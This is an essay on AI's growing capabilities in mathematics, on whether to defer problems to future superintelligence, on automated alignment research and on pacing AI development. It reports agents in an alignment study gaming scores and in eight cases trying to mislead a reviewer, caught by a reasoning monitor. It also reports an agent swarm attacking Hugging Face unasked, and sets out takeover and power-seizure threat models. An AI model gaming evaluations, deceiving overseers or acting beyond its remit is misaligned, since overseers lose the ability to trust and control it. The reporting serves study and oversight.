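In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* with 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many had Lean proofs, and the company warned that those without one could contain errors. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that the release contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. How well established a result is depends on whether it has a Lean proof and whether anyone has confirmed that the code states the right theorem.

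Machines may also produce more results than people can keep up with. Suppose it takes ten mathematicians a year to work out the ideas behind one result and explain them to others. Then 377 results would take 3,770 person-years. If a company released that many every month, about 45,000 mathematicians would have to work full time on explaining them. Ten is only a guess, and some results will need far less work. But even if people could follow every explanation, they might understand only a small and shrinking fraction of what machines had discovered.

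Later in October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a consistent piece of mathematics. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, after checking that the Lean version, about a million lines long, stated the right problem. But they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The committee published the code but not the written proof.

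The proof builds on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, found nothing in Balaban's programme that would have stopped it from working, but said it was very complicated. He believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, enough able and willing people could have done what the AI did. In Vinge's terms, that is closer to weak superhumanity than to strong.

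### The Riemann hypothesis

The most extreme case so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to the estimate from a well-known formula. Much other mathematics relies on the hypothesis being true, and almost nobody had doubted it.

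Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a written version, which he said would run to more than 250,000 pages. Someone reading 20 pages every working day would need about 50 years to finish it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the two organisations that maintain Lean and its shared library certified the statement and the proof the next day. Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and describes them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel also accepted them.

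Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. That is a much smaller task than checking the proof, because the statement takes up only a tiny part of the code. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier for claims like this, and people can answer them without understanding the proof. To answer them, someone has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the ordinary one, that the code compiles and really does prove that statement, and that no bug in the kernel let a false step through.

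On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page, human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems that put this readable proof in doubt, yet mathematicians were nearly certain of Alpöge's proof, which nobody had read. Maynard put his confidence in it at 98 or 99%, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

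Alpöge himself didn't fully understand the proof. He had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. Claude then supplied key steps in areas where he wasn't yet an expert. He warned that his own summary of those parts "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof in this state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, but wrote that a proof and the understanding of it are now "clearly two quite different things".

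Other mathematicians immediately began trying to understand the proof. Rubinstein had a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version a day later, written with the help of three AI systems. It is a working draft that reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements, none of which it proves outright. A shortened version of the Lean proof was also available by 25 November. Alpöge expects someone to find a simpler proof that makes most of his argument unnecessary.

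Whether he is right matters for Deutsch's view that people with the right concepts needn't repeat every step of a long calculation. The Riemann proof will be a good example for Deutsch if mathematicians reduce the 250,000 pages to a few hundred that a graduate student can follow. If decades of work still leave them with only a very long list of steps, it will be an example of a truth that people can establish but can't understand. A few days of work can't settle this, and even decades of failure wouldn't prove that no short explanation exists.

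The case is less useful as a test of Wolpert's view. He worries about truths that no finite string of symbols can express, but anything a machine can prove in Lean can be expressed in a finite string that people can write down.

### Why a wider gap might be different

In all these cases people understood more than Vinge's goldfish could. They could state what the machine had achieved, and in chess and Go they picked up some of its ideas. In mathematics they could establish that a result was true even when they couldn't explain why. This is good evidence against the claim that anything smarter than us must be wholly unintelligible to us.

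But the learners were often the best in the world, and what they had to learn was only slightly beyond what they knew. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because AlphaZero's concepts might lie just beyond what they could find themselves. An ordinary club player would probably have learned much less from the same puzzles. A general superintelligence would be ahead in medicine, law, engineering and everything else at once, and nobody is a top expert in all of them. Even if a specialist could follow each part of its plan, perhaps no one could follow how the parts fitted together.

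In these cases, people were also studying something that stayed fixed. AlphaZero didn't improve while the grandmasters studied its moves, and the Riemann proof will be the same in ten years. Go players gained about two percentage points in the first two years and then levelled off, whereas AlphaGo Zero overtook its predecessor within months. A system that kept improving could leave people studying ideas it no longer used.

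Proof checkers also need an exact statement to check. Mathematicians have had one for the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, but a government that asked a superintelligence for a fair pension system couldn't write down what it wanted in a form that a computer could verify. The government could check that contributions covered payments, but a plan that passed might still harm people in a way nobody had thought to rule out.

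Outside mathematics, people usually check an answer by trying it out. Patients could tell that aspirin relieved their pain, so doctors prescribed it for more than 70 years before anyone discovered how it worked. A trial can't rule out harms that appear only after it ends, but doctors can stop prescribing a drug that turns out to be dangerous. If a machine recommended a way of cooling the planet that no scientist could explain, people could test parts of it in a laboratory, but they could test the whole method only on the Earth itself.

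## When a problem can be left to a later intelligence

Someone who expects a superintelligence within twenty years might ask why scientists are studying ways to cool the planet now, since a far more capable mind could presumably find a better method faster. The same question applies to work on cancer drugs and space treaties.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe and then reject an argument for deferring every problem except alignment. On this argument, if the first superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems better than they could have themselves. Either way, alignment is the only problem worth working on now. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this all-or-nothing view is common among people who expect superintelligent AI, and cite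 Yudkowsky as an example.

The blogger Scott Alexander's FAQ on superintelligence contains an older argument for leaving the problem to later people instead of a later machine. If progress is slow, the people living when superintelligence is close will be better equipped to plan for it than we are. That seems right, but it justifies waiting only if progress is slow, and people who wait to find out may have no time left if it is fast. Later generations will also inherit only the knowledge and institutions that earlier people built.

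### What the dilemma assumes

An aligned system pursues the aims of its makers or users, which other people may not share. If a general who has seized power controls the superintelligence, it will help him keep power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes earlier than that of an AI takeover, because AI systems could take over more easily with help from people who already have a lot of power. The general might need only AI of intermediate ability to seize power. By the time a superintelligence existed, nobody else would be able to ask it to restore the balance of power.

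The claim about misaligned systems is also too strong, because some preparations affect whether anyone builds such a system. For example, a government whose officials understood AI might notice that a company was neglecting safety and order it to stop. Other preparations, such as a list of promising drugs, would be useless after a misaligned system took over.

The dilemma also assumes that superintelligence arrives all at once, before the problems it has to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead expect many problems to arrive close together while AI is still improving. They estimate that the research effort of AI systems is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. They argue that if this continues until AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years, although bottlenecks would slow some fields.

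MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Because people don't speed up along with their technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest imagining the century at its normal pace, with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The people in charge of such a world might not have time to ask for advice, even if excellent advice were available.

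### Problems that won't wait

The simplest reason not to leave a problem to a later intelligence is that the problem may arrive first. AI that can disrupt public debate, for instance by producing persuasive falsehoods, might exist before AI that can help people deal with the disruption. Sometimes people can postpone the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System without wide approval. They think whoever reached a star system first could probably defend it indefinitely, so a delay would give people time to consult a superintelligence before a race to claim star systems began.

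People can influence other problems only well before they arise. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last significant agreement has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. A superintelligence might quickly draft a better treaty, but every government that benefited from the old one would have a reason to refuse it.

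One objection to setting precedents early is that a treaty lasting 60 years would keep its mistakes in force for that long, and its drafters would know less about space settlement than anyone who came after them. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly answer this by suggesting that some rules could be temporary or conditional. For example, a limit on claiming resources in space might apply only once the space economy had reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. Such a rule would leave people free to change their minds, but it would also be easier for a powerful country to abandon.

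Some work takes a long time. If a treaty takes six years to negotiate, the talks have to begin six years before the problem arrives, and a superintelligence may not be able to hurry the negotiators much. Politicians and company directors hold their posts for years, so the people who take office shortly before an intelligence explosion will probably make the decisions during it. They will also rely largely on what they already know. AI researchers have influence now because companies need them, and they could refuse as a group to work for a reckless employer. They would lose most of that influence once AI could do their jobs.

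### A deal that only works in advance

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20% chance of being first and then controlling everything, and that its rival has the other 80%. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

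On average, both options give the country 20%, but it should prefer the guarantee. A fifth of the enormous wealth that superintelligence could bring would make the country secure and very rich, and each further fifth would add less. If, for illustration, the value of a share is its square root, so that having everything is worth 1, then a guaranteed 20% is worth about 0.45 and a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.20. The rival gains too, since a guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.89 and an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.80.

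The leader gains less from a deal as its lead grows. With a 99% chance of winning, the guarantee is worth 0.995 and the gamble 0.99, so the deal gains it almost nothing. A country that has already won can only lose by sharing. A leader that wants total control for its own sake may never find the deal attractive.

Even if both sides sign, the winner has to keep its promise when it no longer has any reason to and may be strong enough to ignore everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible is very challenging, and suggest that AI could help. So one of their best examples of something to do early may depend on help from later AI.

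### Changing the help itself

Early work can also bring AI's help sooner. Collecting good data on a problem, or stating it precisely, may let AI solve it months earlier, which could matter a great deal in a period of very rapid change. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best AI models available to the public. A government that fixes its purchasing rules and trains its staff now could have expert advice from AI during a crisis, instead of still waiting for approval when the crisis ends.

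Early decisions can also change the kind of help a superintelligence gives. A superintelligent adviser might flatter a president or question his assumptions, depending on how its developers trained it. Its developers also have to decide what it should do if the president gives an order that may violate the constitution, and how sure it must be before it refuses. Early decisions also affect who gets the help. If only a few company heads can consult a superintelligence, other people will find it hard to hold them to account.

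MacAskill and Moorhouse would still defer some work. They see little benefit in spending more on searching for drugs by hand if AI is about to transform the search. They also expect nanotechnology and technology for shaping people's preferences to come late, so they would do little about them now beyond having a few people develop expertise.

Their criteria give reasons why waiting might fail but don't specify how strong those reasons have to be. Almost every project involves some delay or sets some precedent, so an enthusiast could use the list to justify nearly any of them.

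### When early work is worth its cost

A simple rule helps to separate the cases. It makes sense to act now if

cost of acting now < chance that help comes too late × loss that early work would avert.

Suppose a project costs $1 billion, there is a 10% chance that help will come too late, and in that case the early work would avert a loss of $100 billion. The expected benefit of acting now is 0.10 × $100 billion = $10 billion, ten times the cost. The project would break even at a 1% chance, which is the cost divided by the loss.

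| Chance that help comes too late | Value of acting now | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 |
| 2% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 49 |

When the possible loss is large and working on a problem now takes few resources, deferring it is justified only if a superintelligence is nearly certain to solve it in time. A planner who is 95% sure of that can still have good reason to work on the problem now.

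We can also use the rule to test the claim that preparations are useless if superintelligence is misaligned. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a misaligned system will make the project worthless, independently of whether help comes too late. The value of acting falls from 10 to 7, still well above the cost, and drops below it only if that chance exceeds 90%. Someone who thinks the chance is lower can't dismiss the project on these grounds, though they might still find that the money does more good in alignment research.

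The rule counts only the loss that early work would avert, which may be much less than the whole loss. If a treaty has only a one-in-ten chance of holding, it averts a loss of 10 on average instead of 100, and the break-even chance rises to 10%.

For example, if chemists would find a drug in eight years and AI would find it in six, the chemists' work doesn't get the drug to patients any sooner. If AI would take nine years, their work gets it to patients a year earlier, which could matter a great deal to them. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later. MacAskill and Moorhouse are probably right that extra spending on manual searches has limited benefits if AI that can do them is close, but it would be a mistake to stop the searches because of a forecast.

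Someone who decides to wait also has to know when to stop. If AI improves in many modest steps, no single step may look like the moment to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a signal in advance, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. The rule itself has a more basic limitation, since nobody can estimate the probability of an outcome they haven't thought of, or the loss it would cause.

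### Handing over alignment research

The dilemma makes alignment the one problem people can't defer. AI companies nevertheless hope to hand much of the work to systems well below superintelligence. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested how well current AI can do this work.

The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small AI model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests. The agents could see one another's results and used them to choose what to try next.

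The score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes. If a model behaves well 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 30 of the missing 40 points, or 75%. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of about 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

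Chen and colleagues also tried to prevent shortcuts. They hid the test questions from the agents, forbade them to train the small model to copy a stronger one, and rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

According to Anthropic, where Chen and colleagues did the work, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. For each misbehaviour, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents didn't know about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

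For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

This comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The human researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human methods 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see the result as support for dividing the work,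 with people building the tests, agents finding promising methods, and people refining those methods.

The agents also relied heavily on earlier human research. 98% of their methods for flattery used the same published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran this comparison only once, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that AI would have done this work less well if human researchers had put it all off until AI could do it.

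In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. This is a small example of a weaker system helping to align a stronger one, though the two models are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise scores on the same audit that produced these figures, so the released version may be further ahead in ways the audit doesn't measure.

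### What the agents couldn't show

The agents could improve only what people already knew how to measure. A later version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, without the word "reliably". Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them. Others might appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days, and the agents would learn little about those from half-hour training runs.

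Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that honest AIs doing research that is harder to check might produce convincing work with a serious error that neither they nor the people checking it notice. The developers would then build the next system in the false belief that it was safe. The paper sets aside cases where the AI sabotages the work, or where it fails and everyone knows it.

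Help that comes on time but is wrong can be worse than help that comes late, because people who know they have no solution may hold back. A planner applying the act-now rule should therefore count undetected failure as well as delay when estimating the chance that deferral goes wrong. That chance is probably much lower for problems with good tests, so writing tests is one of the more useful things people can do now.

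Some of the agents also cheated. A monitor, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 that could read the agents' reasoning, found attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. As far as the monitor could tell, none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. The agents' reasoning tended to reveal what they were doing, but Anthropic warns that this might not be true of future models.

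### Buying time

People could try to make AI arrive later instead of starting the work earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that companies must slow how fast they make AI more capable. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

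His plan has three parts. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators straight away. The plan doesn't require anyone to stop training new models.

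Slowing AI down delays the solutions it would provide as well as the problems it would cause. Suppose AI would make a new biological weapon possible in 2030 and a defence against it in 2031. If both come a year later, there is still a year with no defence. The delay is useful because some work doesn't slow down with AI. Diplomats can keep negotiating, and researchers can keep studying existing models.

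Amodei thinks there was little to study when people first called for a pause in 2023. He writes that studying alignment with the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He may be right about the research, but governments could have used the years since 2023 to negotiate treaties and train officials, which didn't require better models.

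In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his main proposal, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

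Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports waiting periods but thinks they fall far short of what is needed. His group's model predicts that the proposed one would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model. If they are roughly right, the delay would be much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to use, unless regulators lengthened the wait.

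Lifland doesn't think a year or two would be enough either. He believes that people need many years to learn how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, and that the United States isn't far enough ahead of China to take that long alone. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

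Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei's original plan would slow the car to about 50, but that the driver needs to stop. Anthropic has since promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. Häggström thinks this is more like slowing to 85. Even if reaching a dangerous level took six more generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days.

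The driving metaphor works if nobody knows where the edge is and slowing down gives no better view. Amodei's case depends on the view improving as researchers learn from each model before they build the next. His critics could accept that researchers learn this way and still say that he is moving too fast to use what they learn.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. It had some grounds for this. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips.

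Delay would also harm people who are ill now, if AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects. Suppose a year's delay meant that 20 million people died of diseases that AI would otherwise have cured in time, and that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. The delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. Amodei and Lifland would both expect a well-used year to lower it by much more than that. But if another country built the dangerous system during that year, the 20 million people would still die, and the delay might have made nobody safer.

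## How to plan for what cannot be pictured

A planner can't apply the act-now rule to an outcome she hasn't thought of.

Around 1930, chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safer gas for refrigerators. They could have estimated probabilities for how much the gas would cost or how often it would leak. But the first published warning that CFCs might destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light, came in 1974. The chemists didn't assign this outcome a probability, even a low one, because they hadn't thought of it. This is called unawareness, and planners can't fix it by calculating more carefully.

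*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) adds that a planner can list an outcome that is still too vague to evaluate. For example, "misaligned AIs take over" covers futures that might differ enormously in how bad they are.

One remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else". A planner might set it at 10% after counting how often surprises have upset similar plans. But she also has to estimate how good or bad "something else" would be. Suppose her plan gains 10 points in the outcomes she has listed, which adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to its expected value. If the unlisted outcomes could be worth anything from −200 to 200 on average, they add between −20 and 20. The plan's expected value is then between −11 and 29, and she has no evidence for narrowing that range.

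### DiGiovanni's argument

DiGiovanni thinks this problem is fatal to one kind of planning. His argument is about impartial altruists, who give moral weight to everyone their acts affect, however far away in space or time. It has three premises:

1. To justify preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, we need a reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would rate it higher.
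2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding is that coarse for every pair of acts.

He concludes that impartial altruism never justifies preferring any act to any other, including doing nothing.

The third premise is the most surprising. DiGiovanni argues that the largest effects of our acts may depend on things nobody has observed, such as the development of superintelligence or a civilisation spread across space. He also notes how often altruists have discovered a consideration that showed a plan they thought was good to be bad. Someone who had never heard of the alignment problem, for example, might want to build a superintelligence as fast as possible so that it could prevent every other disaster.

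DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, develops the argument using ranges of expected value like the one above. He counts one act as better than another only if it comes out ahead on every plausible way of filling in the missing numbers. The planner's range runs from −11 to 29, so she has no impartial reason to adopt or reject her plan.

The argument doesn't apply to every decision. DiGiovanni thinks we can trust our judgement where we understand how our acts produce their effects and have a consistent record of success in similar cases. A city planning a reservoir meets both conditions, but a government planning for superintelligence meets neither, even if it cares only about its own citizens for the next 30 years. Such a government still has a milder problem than someone who cares about the whole future, because it has far fewer consequences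 to weigh.

### Replies to the argument

The simplest reply is that we don't know whether the unknown effects are good or bad, so we should assume they cancel out and decide on the effects we know. DiGiovanni answers that the next discovery would upset this balance. A chemist who learned about the ozone layer would have reason to suspect that other gases had hidden harms too. He seems right that exact balance is implausible. But a small imbalance wouldn't matter if the known effects were large, so the dispute is about whether anyone can put a limit on its size.

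The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) that DiGiovanni has confused a difficult question with an unanswerable one. Someone who can't yet tell which of two policies is better may still find out, but DiGiovanni's conclusion implies the much stronger claim that no realistic amount of investigation would help. Chappell also thinks we should be more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad than that all three premises are true.

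A commenter replied by imagining an "Anti-Richard", who guesses that nuclear war would be good because the survivors would be more peaceful, and asked why anyone should trust one Richard over the other. Chappell answered that a sceptic can ask this about any belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past, and that we have no choice but to judge the reasons themselves. His example is convincing, but few planning decisions are as clear as whether to start a nuclear war. Someone could agree with him about nuclear war and still have no idea whether speeding up AI research would do more good than harm over the next thousand years.

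For the less obvious cases, Chappell suggests that an act that does good in the short run is more likely than not to do good in the long run. CFCs are a counterexample, but he claims only that this principle usually holds. It is harder to apply when people disagree about what counts as good in the short run. The same commenter noted that humans harm huge numbers of farmed animals, so even saving a human life might look bad if we count only its visible effects.

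A different reply accepts that the ranges are wide and rejects the test. Magnus Vinding makes it in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. The essay shared second place among 76 entries in an August 2026 competition for criticisms of DiGiovanni's argument, run by the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism (Aldred, 2026, *Results cluelessness critiques competition*). Vinding objects that a single contrary estimate can block a plan that all the others strongly support. He proposes that whether one option is better than another can be a matter of degree. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths.

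The planner's range has a midpoint of 9 and a half-width of 20. Doing nothing scores zero, so the plan is better than doing nothing to degree 9/20, or 0.45, on a scale from −1 to 1. This seems more sensible than having no view. But the result depends on where the range ends. If the unlisted outcomes could be as bad as −400 instead of −200, the range becomes −31 to 29, and the degree falls to about −0.03. The planner cannot tell from her evidence which limit to use.

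One of the three judges made this objection in general terms, calling the boundaries of such ranges "hopelessly fuzzy". The judges, including DiGiovanni, said none of the essays had significantly changed their minds. Vinding's idea works best when the limits are rough but not arbitrary, as they might be for a plan to protect a country for 20 years.

In the comments on *Cluelessness*, a reader argued that the dispute makes no difference to what we should do. If DiGiovanni is wrong, we should choose the act that looks best, and if he is right, no act is better than that one, so we lose nothing by choosing it anyway. This would be a good reply if we cared only about impartial altruism, but DiGiovanni points out that we also have other values, such as honesty and compassion, which still give us reasons to act. For example, a campaigner might consider misleading the public for the sake of trillions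 of future people. If DiGiovanni is right, she has no reason to do it for their sake, but she still has a reason to be honest.

### What past forecasters foresaw

People have been forecasting new technology for long enough that we can check their record. Holden Karnofsky, who has funded research on the long-term future, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) that he wanted people who had thought reasonably carefully about developments somewhat like AI and who weren't famous for having been right. Studying only forecasters known for their accuracy would make forecasting look easier than it is.

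Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, scored the writers' nonfiction predictions and concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either", and that futurism might work fine. The blogger Dan Luu disagreed. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he examined many past predictions in detail and concluded that futurists have done quite badly, which he takes as evidence against today's attempts to plan for the distant future.

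They could disagree partly because the share of correct predictions means little without a standard of comparison. Getting half of your predictions right is impressive if informed people at the time gave each a 5% chance, and poor if most were safe bets. A score also covers only the predictions that someone made. A writer who got ten out of ten right would have a perfect score even without mentioning the most important invention of the century, so we can learn little about unawareness from even an excellent score.

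Asimov's predictions in his 1964 article "Visit to the World's Fair of 2014" were partly right. He expected people to see as well as hear each other on the telephone, and thought robots would be neither common nor very good. Both were about right. He also expected household appliances to run without cords, on batteries powered by radioactive isotopes. He correctly predicted some of what people would be able to do, but not how they would do it.

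*Futurism's Track Record*, an online post based on its author's reading of many old forecasts, describes a similar pattern. Futurists were much better than the educated opinion of their day at foreseeing what would be technically possible, but they were often too optimistic about dates and showed little ability to predict long-term social consequences. The author presents this as an impression, not the result of a systematic survey.

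Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 was too optimistic, while Vinge's wider range, from 2005 to 2030, hasn't ended yet. We can't use either forecast to judge their descriptions of what would follow.

If MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century began in 1925, everything invented by 2025 would arrive by 1935. A planner in 1925 could have expected faster aeroplanes and more destructive bombs. H. G. Wells had already written about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, though he imagined them exploding for days. But physicists hadn't discovered the neutron or nuclear fission, so nobody could have drafted rules for enriching uranium. In the compressed century, the planner would have about two years between the discovery of fission and a world with hydrogen bombs.

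In June 1925, diplomats in Geneva signed a protocol that banned the use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare". Nobody had yet built a modern biological weapon or knew what genes were made of. The diplomats described the weapons by what they would do, so the ban also covered later ones that they couldn't have pictured. But the protocol didn't forbid countries to make or store such weapons, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used them in China. A better picture of the technology would probably not have closed these gaps, since they came from what governments were willing to accept.

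### Stories and their many steps

People who doubt that superintelligence is dangerous often ask for a detailed account of how it would do harm. This is reasonable because a vague claim is hard to test. But each added detail makes the account less likely to come true. If an account has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

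In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon said they told no detailed stories because a story can be improbable even when each step is probable. They argued instead for general claims, such as that machines would have certain advantages over brains.

Readers tend to find a story more believable as it gains detail, even though added detail can't make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would then break off. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although this scenario includes the same break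 in relations.

The physicist Michael Nielsen has described an impasse in arguments about AI. If people worried about AI give a specific scenario, doubters find a weak step or explain how people would prevent it. If they say only that a superintelligence would find a way to cause harm, doubters reply that this argument could justify any fear.

An outcome can be likely even if each particular story of how it happens is unlikely, because many different stories may lead to it. If there were 20 separate routes to an outcome, each with a 2% chance and no two able to happen together, the outcome would have a 40% chance. Refuting one route would lower that by only two percentage points. But someone who believes in the outcome still has to give a reason to think the other 19 exist, and the claim that a greater mind would find them is only as strong as the evidence about that mind's abilities and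 aims.

### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, takes the opposite approach to Muehlhauser and Salamon. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as its AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work out a specific possibility in detail, even an unlikely one. The team aimed for the most plausible story they could tell with that much detail.

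A detailed story can also be checked against events while the forecast is still useful. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) did this and put the pace of real progress at about 65% of the story's. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. But the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, well short of the 85% the story predicted.

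The overall grade depends on the averaging method. The team grouped the predictions by subject before averaging, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Without grouping, the average of the 15 is 75% and the median is 84%.

The latest grading, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), puts progress at 70–90% of the story's pace. The team also dropped some old predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up. They calculate that at 75% of the story's pace, a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones starting in mid-2027. At 60%, this would happen in early 2028.

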